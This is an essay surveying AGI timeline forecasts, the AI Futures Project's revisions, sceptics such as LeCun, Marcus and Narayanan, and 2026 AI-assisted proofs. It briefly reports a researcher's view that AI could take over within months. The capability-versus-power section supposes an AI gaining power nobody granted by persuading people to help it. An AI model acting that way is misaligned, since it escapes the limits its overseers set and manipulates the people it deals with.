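The best-known argument for short timelines is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how an AI company might automate its own research and build superintelligence. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and is doing most remote work at an expert level within several months. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down.

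Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. For the authors, 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode), while their medians were later. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving in each year:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 35% |

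In this forecast, no single year is more likely for the arrival of AGI than 2027. But the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the cumulative chance does not pass 50% until 2029. The forecaster could therefore honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking that AGI will probably arrive later.

The title also reflects when the project began. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. That median was 2027 in January 2024 and had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander called the story roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower.

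### How the AI Futures Project has changed its dates

The group forecasts several milestones, and news reports often mix them up:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
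- **AGI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's own name for this is "top-expert-dominating AI".
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how two members' median forecasts for the arrival of AGI changed up to January 2026. In April the group said its medians had become earlier by about a year and a half, and the last row of the table applies that change.

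| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2021 the two forecasters' dates for AGI were 31 years apart, and most of the gap closed because Lifland changed his forecast. Since 2025 both have moved their dates later and then earlier, as they shared models and evidence.

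The later dates came partly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

Several newspapers misreported this. They compared the previous most likely year with a date from the new model, and they attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo when it had been calculated from Lifland's assumptions. News items in October 2026 that gave Kokotajlo's forecast as 2034 were repeating a figure from January.

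By then the group had instead moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. The April change came mainly because new models kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons.

There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They use the same model with different settings and then adjust the results. Lifland adds time in case the model contains mistakes. In one comparison of their views, the AI Futures Project attributes the biggest remaining difference to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that coding agents will reach that level in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that they will take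 longer.

The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is from 10 November 2026. It used METR's estimates that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the forecast chance of that result by November had been below 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings. The dates had been pushed back in 2025 on the assumption that AI would not speed up research much before it fully automated coding, and that assumption now looked wrong.

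All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The authors' different methods gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

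None of this is a forecast of superintelligence in 2027, although *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that month that experts thought it might arrive as soon as the following year. The group's July scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do not step in. Its title refers to 2040 because the group thinks governments should delay superintelligence until then.

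Other people changed their minds in November too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to one report.

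### The profit motive

Company leaders need to raise money, which is easier when their technology is expected to transform the economy in three years rather than thirty. That is a good reason to give their word less weight, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

Some of their statements are not obviously sales pitches. In September 2026, Amodei told Jo Ling Kent of CBS News, "We need to slow down." But a sceptic could reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful a company's product is, and that a slowdown suits a company that is already among the leaders.

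A better reply is that people with no AI to sell have reached similar dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after a public split, and the AI Futures Project now wants AI companies to pause frontier development. The group also moved its dates later during 2025, even though the title of its most famous work, "AI 2027", gave it a reason not to. But it has a reputation to protect, and it admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose their estimates.

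The larger problem is that these outside forecasts rely on information from the companies. The five-month doubling time for coding uplift draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures are also different kinds of average, since the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

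Asking the question differently can produce a much smaller number. Tadepalli cites an OpenAI survey in which the typical researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. From this, he calculates a speedup of only about 1.3 times. The total benefit of AI must be larger, because the survey compares the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 4 shows how much a forecast can depend on whose staff answer and what they are asked.

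METR's November report carried so much weight partly because METR is an outside organization that had examined Anthropic from the inside. But it was one report about one company, and no outsider has a comparable record for the whole industry.

### Is Anthropic's date too early?

Some people who expect AGI fairly soon think Anthropic's prediction is too early. Greenblatt considers powerful AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, but in late 2025 gave it only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

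To test the prediction, Greenblatt first defined powerful AI as AI that could automate AI research almost completely, along with most scientific work that people can do remotely and the vast majority of remote office jobs. Greenblatt then took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed it to end in March 2027, and worked backwards. On that schedule, research engineers using AI would work nearly three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. AI would replace them completely by December and take over AI research as a whole in February 2027.

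Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. The trend in METR's time horizons suggested that AI would handle tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, which falls short of replacing human engineers. Greenblatt also expected delays in the final stage, because the last few skills a job requires may be the hardest to automate, and because the best engineers are harder to beat than good ones.

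Defenders of Anthropic can say that Greenblatt read "we expect" as a probability of about 50%, although the submission said "could". They can also point to what has happened since. Greenblatt estimated that AI would have to make engineers about ten times faster to speed up overall progress by 70%, and expected it to make them only 1.75 times faster by the end of 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up overall progress by 70%. If that estimate is right, progress in 2026 has been closer to the schedule Greenblatt built for Anthropic than to the one Greenblatt expected.

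They may be wrong. Tadepalli thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration could come from giving researchers more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. A year of progress that matches the schedule also would not make its final date likely. Greenblatt wrote in advance that if AI kept to the schedule through June 2026, the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise only to about 15%, and would reach 50% by the start of 2031. The AI Futures Project's November dates are earlier than Greenblatt's, but most of its methods put the superhuman AI researcher in mid-2027 or later, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI harder to achieve.

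Anthropic could therefore miss its date by a year or two and still be closer than the median respondent in any of the broad surveys. Greenblatt proposes calling the prediction false if AI obviously can't do this kind of automation at the start of July 2027.

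## The case that current methods will not reach AGI soon

Forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that the abilities researchers can measure will keep improving and that the other abilities AGI needs will follow. Researchers who expect a longer wait think today's models lack abilities that more computing power won't supply. Most of the field seemed to agree in early 2025, when 76% of respondents to an AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But the doubters disagree about which abilities are missing, so a result that refutes one doubter's argument may not affect another's.

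### Learning on the job

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave as a central reason for doubting short timelines that language models do not keep learning as they work. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and these normally stay fixed after release. The model can use any text in front of it during a task, but it carries nothing over to the next task except saved notes. A new accountant makes fewer mistakes after six months, having learned which clients send their receipts late and which figures the boss will question, whereas a model still has only what it knew on its first day, plus its notes.

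This argument would be much weaker if a model got better at a job over six months, as a good recruit does, without its developer retraining it. It would also be much weaker if models replaced such workers without learning on the job, because that would mean good notes are enough to do the work.

A 2026 project suggests that AI agents can accomplish a lot with written notes. In August, a team of Claude agents began turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and they finished in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents worked in parallel, checked one another's statements, and could read what the others had established. Notes work well for theorems, which mean the same thing to every reader, but they may work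 less well for passing on what an accountant knows about the boss.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018, said while he was Meta's chief AI scientist that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He has since left to build "world models" at his start-up AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model learns how physical things behave and predicts the result of taking a particular action.

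LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about a word long), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

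Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. But his totals for a child's visual data and a model's training text are about the same, so the calculation can't show that models have too little data. The argument has to rest on the kind of data, and on the claim that text leaves out most of what a child learns about objects, space, and cause and effect. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of learning. By this method, a child who stares at a ceiling for an hour takes in about seven gigabytes. People blind from birth receive no visual data, and they grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

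In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without being trained for it, or a car that can drive itself in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive within hours (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports the speech). These examples suggest that his argument would be much weaker if a language model could run a robot that cleaned a kitchen it had never seen before.

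The record on this test supports LeCun. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, such as folding clothes and washing dishes, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual report on AI. That figure is from April, and at the current pace robots may have improved considerably in the eight months since, but 12% is far from reliable housework.

How much this delays AGI depends on the definition. HLMI covers every task, so it can't arrive while robots still can't wash dishes. LEAP's AGI and Amodei's powerful AI could, because they don't require physical work. LeCun's objection is to current methods, so AGI could still arrive soon if world models work as well as he hopes, but from a company like AMI instead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

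### Skills that people find easy

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away because the skills people find easy are often the hardest to automate. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while algebra is a recent invention that most people do badly. A machine can therefore overtake people at algebra long before it can tie a shoelace. On this view, excellent results in mathematics are a poor guide to how much work remains.

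The argument applies to long projects as well as robots. A long project requires keeping to a goal for months, noticing when the plan has stopped working, and dealing with whatever comes up. People do this without thinking of it as a special talent. If AI improved at such work as quickly as it has improved at mathematics, Erdil's case that AGI is decades away would be much weaker.

Lynch reports that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic computer tasks, rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% in spring 2026. But the same summary lists multi-step planning among the things models still do poorly, along with financial analysis and telling the time. The eleven-day Fermat project was long, but unlike most projects that managers run, it had a goal that could not change partway through, and mathematicians had already proved the theorem.

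### Generalising to new problems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks perform well on problems close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. François Chollet, an AI researcher, draws a related distinction between skill and intelligence. Enough practice can produce skill at almost anything, so Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. In each of his ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few coloured grids and has to work out the rule that connects them, which is different for every puzzle. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of the test, but it used an enormous amount of computing power, so in Chollet's terms it was skilled but not efficient.

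Success on a problem unlike anything in the training data would count against Marcus's argument. Such problems are hard to find when the training data includes most of the internet, so a model that seems to reason may have seen something similar before. Famous unsolved problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, since nobody has published an answer for a model to copy.

### What AI proved in 2026

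The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force.

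On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but in an irregular pattern. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate is never much larger than:

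√x × ln(x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and this rule allows the estimate to be wrong by about 28 million, or less than 0.1%.

Riemann expressed the idea through the zeta function, which equals zero at certain points that determine where the primes fall. He thought all the points that matter lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that they all lie less than 1/2 away from it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already reduced that limit to 3/8 when Alpöge made his announcement, and that the new proof reduces it to zero.

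Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how other people tested it within a day. They confirmed that the code compiles, states the hypothesis correctly and proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof, and two of them come with proofs that they can't accept a false one. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true, although nobody yet understands the whole argument.

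### What the proofs show about reasoning

The proofs are very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only recombine sentences they have seen. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve both problems for generations. The speed of the Riemann proof surprised even people who follow AI closely. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that a few days before the proof, the central forecast on Metaculus for a solution was 2035. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had stated that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis.

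It is harder to tell how original the reasoning was. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, according to IT之家. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which may have been such a leap. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof may instead combine a huge number of known ideas in a way no person could have managed. Mathematicians would need to understand it to settle this, and Aaronson expects that to take years.

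Some would say that it is not yet a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight they can share. That reasonably describes what mathematicians want from their work, but a lack of shared insight doesn't make the reasoning any less correct. Their view does suggest that finding a valid argument is only part of a mathematician's job, and that a system that can't explain its discoveries to colleagues falls short of doing "most or all of the intellectual work people do".

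Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have succeeded alone. Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and choosing a direction like that is a large part of research.

OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what AI can do without such guidance. Its model solved hundreds of open problems, most of them from a single prompt. Torres counts 377 results, while Häggström counts 722 manuscripts. But Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not published the failure rate. A model that solved 377 out of 400 problems would be far more reliable than one that solved 377 out of 40,000.

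### Why checking matters

Long arguments are normally dangerous for a system that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right 999 times out of 1,000. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is:

P(n) = 0.999ⁿ

The chance of finishing without an error is about 37% for 1,000 steps and practically zero for a million. But if a checker rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, the errors no longer build up. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeds, a project of n steps can be finished in about 10n attempts on average.

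Lean is this kind of checker. Marcus therefore thinks we can infer little about other fields from the Riemann proof. Medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean or of its library, over two million lines of mathematics that people have written in a form Lean can check. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was of little use for anything else.

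The comparison with Deep Blue understates what Claude can do, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a language model that also writes software and answers questions about tax. Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, and some of his opponents partly agree with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect the methods to work best where there is a clear test. They disagree about how much important work has one, and Yudkowsky's main example of work that does is AI research.

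Most jobs combine work that can be checked quickly and reliably with work that can't. In a tax return, a program can check the arithmetic, but whether an unusual deduction is allowed may depend on a judge. Software can pass all its tests and still not be what the customer wanted. A company that chooses the wrong product may not find out for three years, when it is too late to try the other one. If AGI has to do all of this well, success in mathematics shows progress only on the part with quick and certain feedback.

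### Guessing and uneven ability

When nothing checks a model's answers, it matters more whether the model can tell when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis tests this by asking difficult factual questions and measuring how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it doesn't know. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's October results, the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

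A 59% guessing rate is alarming for anyone who wants a model to handle a company's accounts unsupervised. But Google's models guess far less in the same figures, which weakens the claim that guessing is an unavoidable flaw of language models. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a useless model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of zero.

AI's abilities also remain uneven, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and automated work show. Erdil and Marcus would expect this. But weak spots have been disappearing quickly. According to Lynch, agents went from solving 15% of cybersecurity problems in 2024 to 93% in the 2026 report. AI's current weaknesses are therefore good evidence that AGI isn't here yet, but weaker evidence that it won't arrive within five years.

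### Who has changed their mind

Marcus has not. He called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but said it did not mean that AGI had arrived, since AGI would not have needed Alpöge's guidance. That is a good answer to anyone who says AGI is already here, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether AGI is three years away or thirty. His record on mathematics is mixed. In September 2024, according to Häggström, he criticised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. But his prediction that year that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields has held up well.

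LeCun hasn't changed his mind either. The Riemann proof fits what he said in Seoul a month earlier, that language models do well at coding and mathematics but not at understanding the physical world. But OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other results before he spoke, so this was not much of a prediction. Robotics will be a better test of his view, because he has been specific about what machines can't do there.

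Other doubts may be right but are too general for any one result to settle. For example, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told AFP in March 2025 that human intelligence is so outstanding that computers will take a long time to match it, if they ever do.

Of the people discussed here, Patel has changed position the most. In 2025 Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back. Mowshowitz reported in November that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Yates, a mathematician, called the Riemann announcement "huge news, if true" on the day it was made. A week later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he wrote that people would remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. His claim is about mathematics, so someone could accept it and still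 agree with LeCun about robots.

Changes of opinion are weak evidence, because opinion has recently moved in both directions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes how predictions that AGI would arrive soon became popular in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of that year, people's forecasts shifted to dates even later than those they had given before the models appeared.

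## The case that AI will spread slowly, whatever the date of AGI

LeCun and Marcus think today's AI lacks abilities that AGI would need. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor make a different case, which would still hold if models gained those abilities soon. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations change more slowly than software does. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

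### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to an economic effect into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method or a better model | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
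| Innovation | Companies turn it into products | An AI code editor | Making products reliable, and learning what each industry needs |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and changing habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, norms and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising institutions |

The limit on invention matters least to the argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

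Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, with better driving producing better data, but the process took more than two decades because a bad car can kill someone. Problems can also stay hidden until a product is in use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests, then missed two thirds of real cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

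AI agents have a similar problem with reliability. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, and a company could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and so only about a 3% chance of getting ten invoices right in a row. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these two cases.

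The essay's main evidence for slow adoption and diffusion is the history of electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the effects of electricity had still not shown up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also changed how they hired and trained workers.

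Unlike electricity, a new AI model can become available to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), but argue that instant release removes only one of many delays. Instant release also helps explain why AI feels so fast. In the 1990s people could put off thinking about the internet until they could afford a computer, but now they have to decide whether to use each new AI tool as soon as they hear about it.

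### Many users, fewer hours

Counting users makes AI's spread look very fast, and counting hours makes it look much slower. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range fit a simple formula:

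Productivity gain ≈ share of hours using AI × gain during those hours

The implied gain during the hours people spend using AI is 25%. If every adult had used AI as much as existing users did, the total gain would have been only about 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. A 10% gain would require people to use AI for 40% of all working hours, or to get much more out of each hour of use.

These figures are more than two years old and predate coding agents, so the share of hours is probably higher now. Claude Code's billions of dollars in revenue suggest that some programmers use AI heavily. But programmers adopt new software unusually quickly, so their habits are a poor guide to AI use in hospitals or courts.

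Similar gaps between the number of users and the depth of use appear elsewhere. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Most American doctors use AI, according to an American Medical Association survey, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

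One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also shows that a product change can quickly remove much of a delay in adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that selected a thinking model automatically.

Employment figures so far fit the slow view. In May 2026, the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Even jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI showed rising employment and wages. Narayanan adds that about ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has grown. He also notes that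 the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, even though AI translation was close to human quality almost a decade ago.

Narayanan's explanation for software engineers is that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and leaves everything else alone, the whole job speeds up by:

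1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/30) ≈ 1.4 times

If coding takes a third of the time needed to build software, even instant coding would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. That limit would disappear if AI could also plan and test products. Cheaper software also increases demand for software, so companies may keep just as many engineers.

In November 2026 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel told a history conference that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). That is a fair description of adoption so far, but it doesn't show that adoption will stay normal if AI becomes much more capable.

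### Where the barriers are low

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, lists six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that it rejects. The first is that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse.

People with short timelines can point out that AI companies face few of these barriers when they use their own models. The people who build a model know its faults, can change their working methods quickly, and don't need to persuade a customer or a medical regulator. Their research could therefore speed up greatly while hospitals are still negotiating their first AI contracts.

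Narayanan replies that the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. Testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and a self-improving model's faster reasoning can't shorten that. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for software, where the product and most of the tests can run entirely on computers.

AI agents might also speed up their own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that organisations rely on knowledge nobody has written down. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, proposes capturing it by paying people to record themselves working, then training the next model on the recordings. A sufficiently capable agent might not need recordings. A firm that hires a remote accountant doesn't redesign its building, because the accountant learns how the firm works. Adopting an agent that learned equally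 well would require much less reorganisation than adopting the electric motor did.

That would weaken the comparison with electricity considerably. But current models don't learn on the job, and good recordings would not settle who is legally responsible when an agent files the wrong accounts.

Harm may also spread faster than benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so their case about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. Someone could accept all their claims about the speed of economic change and still expect AI to cause serious trouble soon. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, similarly argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first without AI being a "normal" technology like earlier ones.

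### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for staying in control of AI depends on separating capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it. Power is the system's ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. If one copy of a model can only read a company's accounts and another can also make payments, they have the same capability, but the second has more power.

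Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes capability with power. The definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials and directing experiments, which are powers that somebody has to grant. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but think companies have good business reasons not to hand over power carelessly, and that regulation can add to those reasons.

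The distinction is useful, but a capable system might gain power nobody meant to give it, for example by persuading someone to help it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. They think people with good tools are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks.

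Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology is irrelevant because people improve by using better tools, including AI. This makes it harder for AI to outperform people, since a human team that can also use AI should lose only if its members make the AI's answers worse, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept can happen in chess.

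### Why no date marks AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI's effects won't be immediate, and that people will be able to recognise it only in retrospect, once those effects have spread. The first atomic bomb was different, because its builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded, and it affected the world immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor see problems with three ways of defining AGI. A definition based on economic impact, like OpenAI's, depends on the world as much as on the system, since AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society forbids it to experiment on patients. Applying a definition based on humanlike understanding would require knowledge of a model's inner workings that nobody has. A definition based on tests would encourage companies to build models that pass them without being useful.

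In July 2026 Narayanan went further and agreed that, in one sense, AGI is already here. He argued that existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, even without improving, as people remove the obstacles one by one. This fits the Princeton argument, but by "AGI" he means something far weaker than HLMI or Amodei's powerful AI.

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how hard it is to use AGI as a milestone. It let OpenAI's board declare that AGI existed and then end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The two companies reportedly settled on a financial test for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, they have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032.

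Still, a milestone can matter even if nobody can say exactly when it is reached. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but parents still have to plan for it. The argument shows that a company's announcement of AGI is a poor trigger for action, but a large rise in ability over two or three years could still make a real difference.

### AGI as a goal and as a promise

Some researchers object to AGI as a goal, whenever it might arrive. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Researchers who all use the term may wrongly assume they share a goal (the "illusion of consensus"). Money or luck, rather than scientific or social merit, can determine what the field pursues (the "goal lottery"). Builders can use a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for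 ("generality debt"). Vague goals also produce weak science, because a claim that a model has moved "closer to AGI" is very hard to disprove.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. A laboratory trying to detect sepsis earlier, for example, can tell whether it has succeeded. If the field needs one unifying goal, though, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

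A vague promise can help a company attract investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which rises around a product and soon fades, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some uncertain future time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so the excitement can last for years. The paper's main example is AGI, which its promoters present as close enough to need money immediately but far enough away that they don't have to deliver it yet. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, partly to pursue AGI, in what was then the largest funding round for a private technology company.

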